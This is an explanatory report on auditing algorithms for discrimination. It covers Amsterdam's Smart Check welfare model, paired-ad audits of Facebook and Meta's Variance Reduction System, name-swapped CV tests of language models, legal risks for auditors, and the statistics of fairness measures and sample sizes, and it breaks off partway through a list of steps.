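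An accuracy score for the diagnostic model would reveal none of this. Yet in an earlier count that Davis and colleagues cite, 57.3% of measures for responsible AI applied to the model and only 3% to the full system. The same problem appears even in the 58 documents. One team set out to audit systems for classifying melanoma but reported only scores for the models. Only 10.3% of the documents covered whether the system's parts were compatible, and only 6.9% covered whether someone had clear authority over its decisions.

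The field is also young. Nearly two-thirds of the documents proposed an audit method instead of applying an existing one, and fewer than 5% referred to an established standard or certification. Most of the audits had no external, independent auditor. In audits involving general-purpose models, the provider and the firm using the model rarely worked together to trace a risk from one to the other. Davis and colleagues conclude that most of this work is closer to evaluation than to formal auditing.

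### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam went through most of these steps with Smart Check, a model for screening welfare applications. Dutch officials had reason to be careful because an earlier national system had helped the government wrongly accuse nearly 35,000 parents of childcare benefit fraud. The cabinet resigned over the scandal in 2021.

In Amsterdam, a caseworker reads each welfare application and can refer it to investigators, who may demand bank statements or visit the applicant's home. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing. The city began designing Smart Check in 2019 to take over the caseworker's first check, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), which republishes a joint investigation by three news organisations. The city hoped to investigate fewer people, find a higher proportion of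 real errors and save €2.4 million a year.

The city's data scientists trained the model on 3,400 past investigations. It used 15 facts about an applicant, such as their assets and previous benefits, and left out gender, nationality and age. Applicants who scored above 0.56 would go to the investigators. The team chose a type of model that lets staff see which facts raised a score.

The training data had a weakness from the start. According to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, more than half of the training cases were labeled "investigation worthy", while caseworkers had flagged only about 7% of people on welfare.

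The city consulted its data protection officer, a municipal privacy commission and the consultancy Deloitte, all of which approved the project. The Participation Council, a 15-member body of benefit recipients and advocates, opposed it. The council first heard of the plan in autumn 2021, and its comments led the team to use fewer variables and to drop age. But in March 2022 the council wrote that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and "should be discontinued". It argued that screening everyone by algorithm was disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

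**The first bias test.** The city went ahead and ran the model on about a year's worth of past applications in May 2022. Staff re-examined the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The city chose one of many ways to define fairness, comparing the share of each group that the model wrongly flagged. The model was 30% more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch citizenship than Dutch citizens, nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women.

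Another definition would have given a different result. The model was wrong about 39.6% of the Dutch applicants it flagged and 33.3% of the others it flagged.

The team also tested its own caseworkers, which agencies rarely do before introducing an algorithm. The caseworkers had the opposite bias and were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

To fix the model, the data scientists changed how much weight each past case had in training. Among cases that had deserved investigation, they gave less weight to applicants with a non-Western nationality and more to those with a Western one. Among cases that had not, they did the reverse. After retraining, the model wrongly flagged almost equal shares of the two groups, and in internal tests it appeared more accurate than the caseworkers.

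The correction covered only nationality. Lighthouse Reports found that the correction widened the gap between full-time parents and other applicants, a gap the city had not tested for. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who informally advised the city, warned that equal results for migrants overall could still hide unfairness to migrant women.

**The live pilot.** In 2023 the city ran nearly 1,600 real applications through the corrected model. Sources disagree about the pilot's dates and design. It ran from April to July according to the *Researchworthiness* entry in the Dutch government's Algorithm Register, and from June to August according to Lighthouse Reports. The Pulitzer Center article says a human reviewed the same applications in parallel, but Lighthouse Reports says the model fully replaced the old screening, so the city could no longer compare the two directly.

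They agree on the results. The bias had reversed. The model was now 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and it was also more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than others. It led to more investigations instead of fewer, and was barely better than caseworkers at finding the applications that needed one. Lighthouse Reports thinks the threshold of 0.56 was too low, which is unsurprising given how many of the training cases had deserved investigation. The city could easily have raised the threshold, but the reversal of the bias is harder to explain.

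**The decision to stop.** The project team wanted about 12 more months to refine the model. In late November 2023, Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, told the city council that he was ending the pilot. He later said he would have found it very hard to justify an algorithm with "enormous bias". The city estimates that it spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

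The testing worked, in that it produced unwelcome evidence and someone with the power to stop the project acted on it. The pilot was essential because the corrected model had passed its earlier test. The scoping was less successful. The Participation Council had objected to the project's purpose 20 months before the project ended, and bias testing could not resolve that objection. The elected city council learned of the project only in March 2023, the month the pilot was due to begin.

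Ending the pilot also returned applicants to caseworkers whose bias the city had measured. Amsterdam promised a report on human bias in the welfare process but has postponed it several times. The register entry for Smart Check, last changed in September 2025, lists it as out of use. The entry still includes the claims that Smart Check treats groups more equally than the existing process and judges applications better than staff, but it omits the pilot's results.

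### What auditors have, and what they lack

Amsterdam had plenty of bias tests and assessment forms, as auditors generally do. For *Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure*, Ojewale, Steed and colleagues (2024) collected 390 audit tools, counting anything from software to checklists, and interviewed 35 people who carry out audits or build audit tools. They sort the tools into seven stages, which cover more than SMACTR's because they include what happens after an audit. Some tools serve more than one stage.

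| Stage | What the tools help auditors do | Tools |
|---|---|---|
| Standards | Decide what to expect of a system, and document it | 184 |
| Performance analysis | Measure accuracy and fairness, or explain outputs | 116 |
| Harms discovery | Find systems and harms that need investigating | 43 |
| Data collection | Gather evidence without the operator's help | 42 |
| Advocacy | Press for change after an audit | 13 |
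| Transparency infrastructure | Use data or models through access the operator provides | 12 |
| Communication | Present the results to a wider audience | 2 |

Even the large categories are less useful than their size suggests. Of the 184 standards tools, 75 are statements of principle or similar documents, and only 8% include any code or data. Auditors told Ojewale and colleagues that they still struggled to turn principles and laws into something they could measure. Only two of the performance tools are specifically for qualitative analysis.

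The search found no tools for cleaning or managing audit data, although one government auditor said that 90% of the work was figuring out what the tables and columns meant. It also found no public registry of audit reports where a city could look up what happened when another city tried a similar model. Ojewale and colleagues searched in English and found mostly Western tools, so they may have missed others.

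A later version of the study, which Kun cites, covers 435 tools. Some newer projects address the shortage of tools for finding harms. *WeAudit* (2025) presents a system that lets ordinary users investigate and report bias in image generators. In a three-week study, 45 people used it to audit Stable Diffusion, and ten industry practitioners then assessed the design. In *Whose Knowledge Counts?* (2026), Zhao, Ryan and colleagues designed audit tools with educators in Hawai'i, where public schools must teach Hawaiian language and culture. AI systems often perform poorly in such settings. *Technical AI Governance in Practice* warns that existing evaluation tools often test in only one language and ignore the context of use.

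Other researchers are giving part of the auditor's work to AI. In *EAIR* (2026), an AI agent audited 100 logs of other AI agents working together and reported 29 problems. Every report cited evidence that a reader could find in the logs, which makes the findings easier to check but doesn't prove them correct.

*Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (2026) describes what practitioners needed from the results of an audit that people and AI agents had done together. They wanted to read the individual exchanges behind each category of failure and to examine the agents that had done the auditing. Their priorities differed, and one put severity before frequency. Most expected to use such audits in a repeating cycle of testing a system, fixing it and testing it again.

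## How do outsiders audit a system they do not control?

When an operator does not cooperate, auditors have to work with what the system shows its users and customers. Sandvig and colleagues set out five ways to do this in 2014. Researchers now also use a sixth, data donation, in which users hand over records of what a platform showed them. The designs differ mainly in how much the auditor controls, which affects whether an audit can identify the cause of a difference or only detect it.

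Suppose an auditor suspects that a website shows women fewer advertisements for well-paid jobs than it shows men.

| Design | What varies | What stays fixed | What the results can show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code review | The inputs, if the auditor can run the code | The code | Whether a written rule treats men and women differently |
| Survey of users | The users, whom the auditor does not control | The questions | Whether men and women report different ads, but not why |
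| Scraping | The pages or searches a program requests | The program's settings and location | Whether different requests bring up different ads |
| Simulated users ("sock puppets") | One trait, such as the gender on the account | The rest of the profile and its browsing | Whether changing the gender changes the ads |
| Recruited users | The task the auditor assigns to each person | The instructions | Whether the task changes the ads, if the auditor assigns it at random |
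| Data donation | The users, whom the auditor does not control | The way of recording | Which ads real people saw, but not why |

Outsiders have difficulty reviewing a system's code because companies treat it as a trade secret, and publishing it can help spammers. The legal scholar Frank Pasquale proposed letting trusted experts hold the code instead. Even they might learn little from reading it, because a program is unlikely to contain an explicit instruction to discriminate, and its behavior depends on the personal data it receives. Sandvig and colleagues therefore doubted that code review alone would be enough.

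Surveys do not disturb the platform, but they rely on people's memory. When researchers compared people's answers with their measured behaviour, error rates in some surveys reached 50%. Women who report seeing fewer well-paid jobs may also have searched for different jobs, which could explain the difference.

Scraping means using a program to request web pages and save the responses. A journalist at *The Atlantic* used it to count 76,897 narrow film genres on Netflix. Scraping suits public information, but a scraper may send requests that no real user would make, and many websites forbid it.

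Sock puppets, which are accounts invented by the auditor, are the closest equivalent of the matched testers who visited landlords. In one study, Google accounts with the gender set to female were shown fewer ads for high-paying jobs than accounts set to male. The main weakness of sock puppets is that they lack the years of clicks and friendships that shape what a real person sees. Large numbers of them might also disturb the system the auditor is trying to measure.

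Sandvig and colleagues thought recruiting users was the most promising option. The auditor pays people, or finds volunteers, to run specified searches and save the results. Websites' bans on bots do not apply to these users, although Sandvig and colleagues found it absurd that a person could legally run the searches when a program imitating a person could not. The drawbacks are the cost and, if people use their own accounts, the differences in their histories.

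Data donors might install a browser extension that records their normal use, without having to perform any tasks. Diakopoulos considers this more realistic than simulating people. But donors choose to take part, so they may not resemble other users. The auditor also cannot vary one factor at a time.

Even a controlled test can leave the cause unclear. Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2021) point out in *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads* that the study of high-paying jobs could not separate the effect of Google's algorithm from other possible causes, such as competition between advertisers. Researchers studying Facebook avoided this problem by buying ads themselves.

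### Paired advertisements on Facebook

An advertiser on Facebook chooses an ad's content, audience and budget. Facebook then decides who in that audience sees it by holding an auction whenever it has space for an ad. The highest bid does not always win, because Facebook also considers its predictions of how likely the person is to respond and how relevant the ad is to them. After HUD sued Facebook over discriminatory advertising, the company said there was "no evidence" that this delivery stage played a part.

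Ali, Korolova and colleagues (2019), in *Discrimination through optimization*, spent more than $8,500 on hundreds of ads to test how Facebook decides who sees them. They first ran identical ads with different daily budgets. With very low budgets, more than 55% of the people who saw the ads were men, but with high budgets fewer than 45% were. This is probably because women cost more to reach, so advertisers with small budgets lose the auctions to show them ads.

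The researchers gave the ads in each experiment the same budget and target audience and ran them at the same time, so they all faced the same competition. The people who saw an ad for bodybuilding were over 75% male on average, while those who saw one for cosmetics were over 90% female.

To test whether Facebook was only responding to who clicked, Ali and colleagues made photographs 98% transparent, so that people saw a white square but software could still read the image. When they targeted all US adults, men made up about 60% of the audience for hidden images with stereotypically male appeal and about 45% for those with stereotypically female appeal. Since viewers could not see any difference, Facebook's software was almost certainly classifying the images and choosing an audience to match.

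Measuring race took more work because Facebook does not report it to advertisers. Ali and colleagues built an audience from North Carolina's public voter records, taking white voters from some parts of the state and Black voters from others. They then inferred viewers' race from Facebook's report on where people saw an ad. About 10% of views came from outside the chosen areas, which added some noise.

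They then advertised eleven kinds of job, using five different pictures for each. Ads for lumber jobs reached an audience that was 90% male and 72% white. The audience for supermarket cashier jobs was 85% female, and the audience for taxi jobs was 75% Black. Among housing ads, the share of Black viewers ranged from 51% to 72%.

These tests rule out the advertiser's targeting and budget as causes, but not the advertiser's words and pictures, which differed between ads. A skewed audience is also not necessarily illegal. US law lets employers prefer people with qualifications that a job genuinely requires, so Facebook could have argued that it was showing each job to the most likely candidates.

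### Two jobs with the same requirements

Imana and colleagues designed their 2021 audit to answer that argument. The pizza chain Domino's and the grocery delivery service Instacart had similar requirements for drivers, but 98% of Domino's drivers were men and more than half of Instacart's were women. If only qualifications mattered, ads for the two jobs should reach about the same proportion of women. If the algorithm was influenced by who already did each job, the Domino's ad should reach relatively more men.

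The researchers ran both ads at the same time, to the same audience, with neutral wording and images. They could not tell how many qualified women were online, but that number was the same for both ads, so it did not affect the comparison between the proportions of women who saw each one. They repeated the test with three audiences, then did the same for software engineers at Nvidia and Netflix and for sales staff at a jeweller and a car dealer. Each ad had a $50 budget.

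"Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads" (2021) tested Facebook and LinkedIn with pairs of ads for jobs that require similar qualifications but employ different proportions of men and women. On Facebook, it found a statistically significant gender skew that qualifications could not explain. For example, an ad for Domino's delivery drivers reached a higher proportion of men than one for Instacart, in line with the make-up of the two workforces. The paper found no such skew on LinkedIn, but it tested too few pairs of ads to rule one out.

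Imana and colleagues took no position on who was legally responsible, but aimed to produce evidence that a regulator could use. Facebook might say that the advertiser had requested the result, because the ads were set to reach people likely to apply. It might also invoke Section 230, a US law that shields platforms from liability for other people's content.

### The settlement, and the system Meta built

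The US government acted on housing ads first. In June 2022, in *United States v. Meta Platforms*, the Justice Department alleged that Meta, Facebook's parent company, used algorithms that relied partly on characteristics such as race and sex. Meta settled the same day. According to Reuters (2022), the company denied wrongdoing but paid the maximum penalty of $115,054 and agreed to change how it delivered housing ads.

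The result was the Variance Reduction System (VRS). It compares the people who see an ad with those who could have seen it, and raises or lowers Meta's bids on the advertiser's behalf to bring the two closer. "Variance" here does not have its usual statistical meaning. It is half the sum of the differences between each group's expected and actual share of views. Suppose men and women should each receive 50% of the views but men receive 40% and women 60%:

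variance = ½ × (|0.5 − 0.4| + |0.5 − 0.6|) = 0.1, or 10%

Meta would have to move 10% of the views from women to men. The expected shares come from all the ads the eligible people saw in the previous 30 days. Meta takes gender from users' profiles and estimates race from surnames and postcodes.

The settlement required 91.7% of housing ads with at least 1,000 views to have a gender variance of 10% or less, and 81% to meet the same limit for race.

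A consultancy, Guidehouse, checked whether Meta met these targets. Meta proposed Guidehouse, subject to the Justice Department's consent, and paid for its work. Every four months Meta sent Guidehouse totals for each ad, and Guidehouse recalculated the variances and compared them with the targets. It did not have access to Meta's internal data or run test ads, so it could check Meta's arithmetic but had little way to check the totals Meta supplied.

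In *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025) ran test ads unrelated to housing, such as ads for hair products and golf. They ran each ad twice, labelling one copy as a housing ad to turn on Meta's Variance Reduction System (VRS). They tested 36 pairs, covering six ads, two characteristics (race and gender) and three audiences.

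Without VRS, racial variance was above 10% in all 18 pairs where it was measured. With VRS, it was below 10% in all 18 and below 5% in 15. Gender variance was already below 5% in 15 of 18 pairs without VRS, so there was little to correct.

That result is weaker than it looks. Imana and colleagues could not see the expected shares Meta used, so they estimated them by averaging the audiences of the ads with VRS on. This assumes VRS works, which is part of what they were testing.

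Their findings on reach and cost do not depend on this assumption. With VRS on, ads reached 9.82% fewer people on average, and reaching each person cost advertisers 12.02% more. In four of six tests with the hair product ad, VRS made the audience more equal, but both of the groups they compared saw less of the ad.

The settlement's terms allowed this because they counted views instead of people. An ad that 100 men see once each and one woman sees 100 times would count as perfectly balanced. The terms also gave an ad with a thousand views the same weight as one with a million. In a sample of about 33,000 political ads, the largest 19% received 78.9% of all views. If housing ads follow a similar pattern, Meta could have met the race target while leaving most views uncorrected, though Imana and colleagues do not show that it did.

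Meta also extended VRS voluntarily to job and credit ads, but without the same legal targets. When Imana and colleagues labelled the hair product ad as housing, 43–44% of its viewers were Black, compared with 55–60% when they labelled it as a job or credit ad and 60–65% without VRS. This was only one ad, repeated with three audiences, but it suggests that the voluntary version changed who saw the ad much less.

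Advertisers can reduce skew themselves by splitting a campaign's budget between groups. In Imana and colleagues' tests, this reached more people in every group than VRS did, at a lower cost. In *Into the Unknown*, Corpus and Koenecke (2026) tested a version of this approach on Google with a US state agency whose ads for small-business support had been reaching too many men. They also reserved money for users whose gender Google could not infer, because targeting only men and women would have excluded these users. The change reduced the skew and cost less than targeting by gender alone.

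The next dispute was about education ads. Corpus and Koenecke cite an audit in which ads for predatory colleges were more likely to reach Black users than white ones. In February 2025 the Equal Rights Center, a civil rights group, sued Meta in Washington, D.C., alleging that it steered ads for for-profit colleges towards Black users. The court refused to dismiss the case that July and, according to Brookings, called the claims "archetypal" discrimination, but it did not decide whether they were true.

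The Justice Department had said that court oversight of the housing settlement would run until June 27, 2026. Corpus and Koenecke's paper, published just before that date, describes VRS as still operating. In late August, Meta's help pages still listed special categories for housing, employment and financial ads, according to a comparison by ConductAtlas (2026). But Meta could keep those categories without running VRS, so the listing does not establish that the system is still in use.

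### The same CV under different names

Paired tests also work on language models. Researchers can repeat Bertrand and Mullainathan's résumé experiment with a model in place of the employer.

In *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models*, An, Huang and colleagues (2025) had five models score about 361,000 invented CVs with randomly assigned names that suggested a race and gender. Among candidates with similar experience, education and skills, the models gave women higher scores but Black men lower ones. An and colleagues estimated that these gaps could change a candidate's chance of getting a job by one to three percentage points.

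Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, made the task more like real recruitment by adding details such as the company's name, a description of its culture and an instruction to be selective. Differences of up to 12% in interview rates then appeared, favouring Black candidates over white ones and women over men.

The two studies agree about women but not about Black men. Each can show that a name changed a model's answer, because the researchers kept everything else the same. But names can also suggest class or age, so a difference between two names is not always due to race alone. The effect may also differ with another model or prompt. An employer's software will have its own model and prompt, so an auditor has to test that software to find out how it treats applicants.

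### When an audit breaks the rules

In 2014 Sandvig and colleagues warned that several of their audit designs might be illegal. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act bans unauthorised access to computers, and it was unclear whether breaking a website's terms of service counted as unauthorised access. One of the researchers had received legal advice that scraping almost certainly broke the law. They contrasted these legal risks with the housing audits of the 1970s, in which testers lied to landlords and took up their time without breaking any law.

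Sandvig and several other researchers challenged the Act in court in 2016. Two of them, Alan Mislove and Christo Wilson, wanted to create fictitious employers and job seekers to test hiring websites for discrimination. In *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), a federal judge decided that violating a public website's terms of service is not in itself a crime under the Act, and dismissed the case because the researchers no longer had reason to fear prosecution.

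In 2021, in *Van Buren v. United States*, the Supreme Court also read the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act narrowly. It ruled that people violate the Act by entering parts of a computer that are off limits to them, not by misusing information they are entitled to see. In 2022 the Justice Department told prosecutors not to bring charges under the Act over terms-of-service violations alone.

A company can still sue for breach of contract or close a researcher's account. Data donation carries legal risk too, even though it doesn't use fake accounts. In 2021 Facebook disabled the accounts of New York University researchers whose browser extension let volunteers donate the political ads they saw, citing its users' privacy. That summer AlgorithmWatch, a German non-profit, ended a similar project on Instagram after what it described as a threat from Facebook.

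In 2023 the social media company X sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a non-profit that had scraped the platform for its research on hate speech. A federal judge dismissed the suit in 2024, concluding that it was about "punishing the Defendants for their speech", but even a suit that fails can be expensive to defend.

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) proposes that AI developers promise not to sue people who test their models in good faith and follow rules for disclosing what they find. Developers would also promise not to suspend these people's accounts, which matters because someone testing whether a chatbot will help with a crime can look much like someone planning one. If the promises were voluntary, companies could still choose not to make them.

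### A right to platform data

Article 40 of the European Union's Digital Services Act requires online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to supply data to researchers. Since October 29, 2025, researchers have been able to apply for these companies' internal data through a national regulator.

Applicants must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and show that they can keep the data secure. They must also publish their results free of charge. Their research must concern "systemic risks" in the EU, such as threats to fundamental rights or elections, or the measures companies take against those risks. If the regulator approves, it sends the company a request for the data. The company then has 15 days to ask for changes, on the grounds that it does not have the data or that sharing it would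 seriously endanger security or confidential information.

Such data could help where the compulsory audits of these platforms fall short. According to *Beyond the Checkbox* (2026), auditors can confirm that a user changed a setting but cannot measure how much the change affected the recommendations.

Article 40 also gives researchers, including those at non-profits, access to data that is already public on these platforms. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing that access. Researchers cannot use Article 40 to obtain data from a bank, a welfare office or the maker of a hiring program.

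## What can the numbers in an audit prove?

Most of the audits described so far compared groups, for example by measuring the share of women among the people who saw an ad. What such a number proves depends on the measure the auditor chose, how many people it covers, and whether the system was predicting the right thing.

### Measures of fairness

Suppose a hiring program selects 100 of 200 male applicants and 19 of 50 female applicants, so the selection rates are 50% and 38%. Auditors can compare groups like these in several ways.

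| Measure | Formula | Data the auditor needs |
|---|---|---|
| Impact ratio | One group's selection rate ÷ the most-selected group's rate | Decisions and group labels |
| Demographic parity gap | One group's selection rate − the other's | Decisions and group labels |
| Difference in false positive rates | For each group, people wrongly flagged ÷ everyone who should not be flagged; then subtract | The above, plus the true outcomes |
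| Difference in false negative rates | For each group, people wrongly missed ÷ everyone who should be flagged; then subtract | The above, plus the true outcomes |
| Calibration | Among people with the same score, the share for whom the prediction comes true, which should be equal in every group | Scores, group labels and true outcomes |

In the example, the impact ratio is 0.38 ÷ 0.50 = 0.76, and the parity gap is 12 points. The other measures are harder to apply to hiring, because an employer never learns how well the people it rejected would have done the job.

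The ratio and the gap can give different impressions. If a program selects 10% of men and 5% of women, the gap is only 5 points but the ratio is 0.5. Researchers sometimes confuse the two. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues, 2025) describes the four-fifths rule as a limit of 0.2 on the gap, which this program would easily meet. The actual rule requires a ratio of at least 0.8, so the program fails it.

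The rule comes from guidelines that US federal agencies adopted in 1978. In the text published by the EEOC (2024), the agency that enforces job discrimination law, a ratio below four-fifths is generally evidence of "adverse impact", meaning that a procedure disadvantages a group whatever the employer intended. A smaller difference can still count as adverse impact if it is both statistically and practically significant, and a larger one may not if it is based on small numbers. An employer can defend a procedure by showing that it is a valid test for the job. A ratio of 0.76 is therefore a reason to investigate, but it does not by itself prove illegal discrimination.

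The four-fifths rule is losing its official status. SHRM's *EEOC Rescinds Longstanding Employee Selection Guidelines* (2026) reports that the EEOC has approved a final rule withdrawing the Uniform Guidelines. According to TrustList's *EEOC votes to rescind the Uniform Guidelines and the four-fifths rule*, the vote was 2–1 on December 8, 2026, and employers remain liable for disparate impact under the Civil Rights Act. Auditors still have reasons to calculate the ratio, since New York City's bias-audit rules require it.

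### Why both sides were right about COMPAS

ProPublica's 2016 analysis of COMPAS, a score for the risk of reoffending, included 3,696 Black and 2,454 white defendants in Broward County, Florida. The journalists treated a medium or high score as a prediction that the person would reoffend, and checked for new offences within two years of the score.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
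| Reoffended | 1,901 of 3,696 (51%) | 966 of 2,454 (39%) |
| False positive rate: flagged, among those who did not reoffend | 805 of 1,795 (45%) | 349 of 1,488 (23%) |
| False negative rate: not flagged, among those who reoffended | 532 of 1,901 (28%) | 461 of 966 (48%) |
| Reoffended, among those flagged | 1,369 of 2,174 (63%) | 505 of 854 (59%) |

ProPublica and Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, both calculated correctly but used different measures. ProPublica emphasised error rates. Among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were almost twice as likely as white defendants to have been flagged. Northpointe replied that a court has to act before it knows who will reoffend, so the relevant measure is how often flags are right. That rate was similar for both groups, which is a rough form of calibration.

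They could disagree because the two groups had different base rates, the share of each group that reoffended. Suppose groups A and B have 1,000 people each, and 500 in A and 300 in B reoffend. A score flags 60% of the reoffenders in each group, and 60% of the people it flags in each group reoffend.

- In group A, the score correctly flags 300 people. They are 60% of everyone it flags, so it flags 500 people and is wrong about 200. Those 200 are 40% of the people in A who did not reoffend.
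- In group B, the score correctly flags 180 people out of 300 and is wrong about 120. Those 120 are only 17% of the 700 people in B who did not reoffend.

The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova set out the general relationship in 2017:

false positive rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − v)/v × (1 − m)

Here p is the base rate, v is the share of flagged people who reoffend, and m is the false negative rate. If two groups have the same v and m but different p, their false positive rates must differ. The only exceptions are a score that never flags anyone wrongly and one that flags no reoffenders. Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved a similar result for calibrated scores with many levels.

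No redesign of COMPAS could therefore have fully satisfied both sides while its predictions were imperfect and the base rates differed. A court could equalise the false positive rates by requiring a higher score before it flagged a Black defendant, but it would then treat Black and white defendants differently even when their estimated risk was the same. If it used one threshold for everyone, a larger share of the people wrongly flagged would be Black. Which is worse depends on what a flag leads to. The case for equal false positive rates is stronger if a flag means months in jail than if it means an offer of drug treatment.

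Both measures also depend on recorded offences. If the police arrest Black people more readily for the same conduct, the base rates are biased, and a score can be perfectly calibrated to those biased records.

Amsterdam's welfare model showed the same conflict. Its false positive rate was higher for non-citizens, but its flags were more often right about them. An auditor who sees such results before choosing a measure can pick whichever one suits the client. Ferrara and colleagues therefore ask auditors to report every measure they tested. Auditors could also commit to a measure in advance and explain whom each kind of error would hurt.

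### How many people an audit needs

In the hiring example, the impact ratio of 0.76 is exact for those 250 applicants but a less reliable estimate of how the program treats applicants in general. With a slightly different group of women, the program might easily have selected 16 or 22 instead of 19, and the ratio would have been 0.64 or 0.88.

Statisticians express this uncertainty as a 95% interval, a range calculated by a method that captures the true value in about 95% of repeated samples. For a ratio, they usually calculate the interval from its logarithm, because a ratio cannot fall below zero but can rise without limit.

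If a program selects x of n applicants, the selection rate is p = x/n, and its variance is p(1 − p)/n. A small change in p changes ln p by that amount divided by p, so the variance of ln p is approximately:

p(1 − p)/n ÷ p² = (1 − p)/(np) = 1/x − 1/n

The logarithm of the impact ratio is the difference between two such logarithms. Their variances add up, and the square root of the total is the standard error:

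standard error = √(1/19 − 1/50 + 1/100 − 1/200) ≈ 0.194

The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on each side:

ln 0.76 ± 1.96 × 0.194 ≈ −0.274 ± 0.380

Converting back from logarithms gives a range from 0.52 to 1.11. The true ratio could be far below the four-fifths limit, or women could have a slight advantage, so the audit shows neither compliance nor a violation.

More data narrows the interval, but slowly, because the standard error shrinks with the square root of the sample size. The table uses fixed selection rates of 50% and 38%.

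| Applicants | 95% interval for the ratio | What the auditor can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| 200 men, 50 women | 0.52 to 1.11 | Very little |
| 2,000 men, 500 women | 0.67 to 0.86 | The program selects women at a lower rate, but the ratio may be above or below 0.8 |
| 11,000 men, 2,750 women | 0.72 to 0.80 | The ratio is probably below 0.8 |

So it takes ten times the data to show clearly that there is a difference, and about 55 times to show that the difference breaks the four-fifths rule. Few employers hire enough people to produce that much data. The federal guidelines addressed this by letting agencies consider results from a longer period, or from similar uses of the same procedure elsewhere. Pooling results works only if the program has not changed in the meantime.

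A similar calculation gives the sample size for a parity gap. When both selection rates are near one half, each rate has a variance of about 0.25/n. To measure the gap to within 5 points either way, an auditor needs:

n = 2 × 0.25 × (1.96 ÷ 0.05)² ≈ 770 people in each group

Measuring the difference between two groups' rates to within 1 percentage point would take about 19,200 people per group, 25 times as many as measuring it to within 5 points. These figures assume rates near one half, which require the largest samples. If the rates are around 10%, about 280 people per group are enough to measure the difference to within 5 points.

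Many audits skip these calculations and compare a single figure with a fixed limit. Ferrara and colleagues tested this practice on the COMPAS data and on US census income data. They split each dataset at random 20 times, trained a model each time, and compared a 10-point limit on the parity gap with a statistical test that accounts for sample size. For one small group of defendants, the gap exceeded the limit in roughly half of the splits but was never statistically significant. For one large group in the income data, the gap was statistically significant even though it was below the limit every time.

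The result of a statistical test depends on the amount of data as well as the size of the gap. A gap of half a point becomes statistically significant with enough data, even if it matters to no one, while a large and harmful gap may not reach significance in a small sample. A confidence interval is more informative than a statement that the gap is or isn't significant, because it shows how large the gap might be and how uncertain the estimate is.

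### Missing labels and small groups

All of these measures require the auditor to know which group each person belongs to, and often nobody has recorded that information. Official data may become scarcer too. The EEOC collected figures on the race and sex of companies' workers for six decades and used them to look for discrimination. In December 2026 it voted to stop collecting them, according to NPR's *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule requiring companies to report workers' race and sex* (2026).

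Auditors can infer the missing labels, as Meta does when it estimates race from surnames and postcodes. The usual American method takes census figures on how common a person's surname is in each racial group and combines them with the racial make-up of the person's neighbourhood. This gives a probability for each group, such as a 70% chance that the person is Black.

Wrong labels can hide a real difference. Suppose two groups of equal size have true selection rates of 50% and 38%, and the auditor puts a random 20% of each group in the other one. The measured rates become:

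0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 38% = 47.6%

0.8 × 38% + 0.2 × 50% = 40.4%

The impact ratio rises from 0.76 to 0.85, so the program appears to pass the four-fifths rule. Collecting more data would not help, because the interval would narrow around the wrong value. In practice, the labelling errors are not random either. Neighbourhood predicts race better in segregated areas, where incomes may also differ, so inferred labels can exaggerate a gap as well as shrink it. An auditor can estimate the size of the problem by asking a sample of people their race and comparing the answers with the inferred labels.

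Even with perfect labels, groups become small when an auditor combines characteristics. *Gender Shades* showed why auditors do this when it found errors concentrated among darker-skinned women. But the six racial categories, three age bands and two sexes in the COMPAS data make 36 combinations, and some contain very few people.

Ferrara and colleagues calculated how large a group must be for an audit to be able to detect bias against it. If a system rejects half of all applicants, it has to reject at least nine people in a group of ten before the difference is statistically significant. If it rejects 90% of all applicants, the group needs at least 35 members, and the system has to reject all of them, because chance could plausibly explain the rejection of everyone in a smaller group.

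An earlier proposal multiplied each group's gap by the group's share of the population so that small groups would cause fewer false alarms, but this also makes serious unfairness to a small group look minor. For small samples, Ferrara and colleagues instead start from an assumption that favours no particular result, update it with the data, and simulate many possible values of the gap. They switch to this method when either group has fewer than 30 people selected or fewer than 30 rejected, as in the hiring example, where 19 women were selected. The resulting intervals are more trustworthy for small groups but still wide.

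Checking many groups also produces false alarms. A test at the usual 5% level has a 5% chance of finding a gap where none exists. With 36 independent tests of a fair system, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95³⁶, or about 84%. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of tests. Each test then needs stronger evidence, and with 36 tests, keeping the interval equally narrow takes about 2.7 times as many people. Auditors can avoid some of this increase by choosing the few most important groups beforehand and treating the other results as leads for a later audit.

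### Choosing better questions

An auditor who can query a system can use each answer to choose the next query, instead of choosing queries at random. Suppose a bank approves every applicant whose credit score is above a secret cutoff between 0 and 1,000. The auditor can ask about a score of 500, then 250 or 750 depending on the answer, and find the cutoff after about ten queries. If the auditor also knows how scores are distributed among men and women, they can then calculate the parity gap.

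Yan and Zhang (2022), in *Active Fairness Auditing*, generalised this idea. Their auditor knows what kind of model the company uses, though not its exact settings, and knows what the population looks like. The procedure has four steps:

1. List every model of that kind that fits the answers so far.
2. Calculate the highest and lowest parity gap among them.
3. Ask the question whose answer will narrow the possibilities most, even in the worst case.
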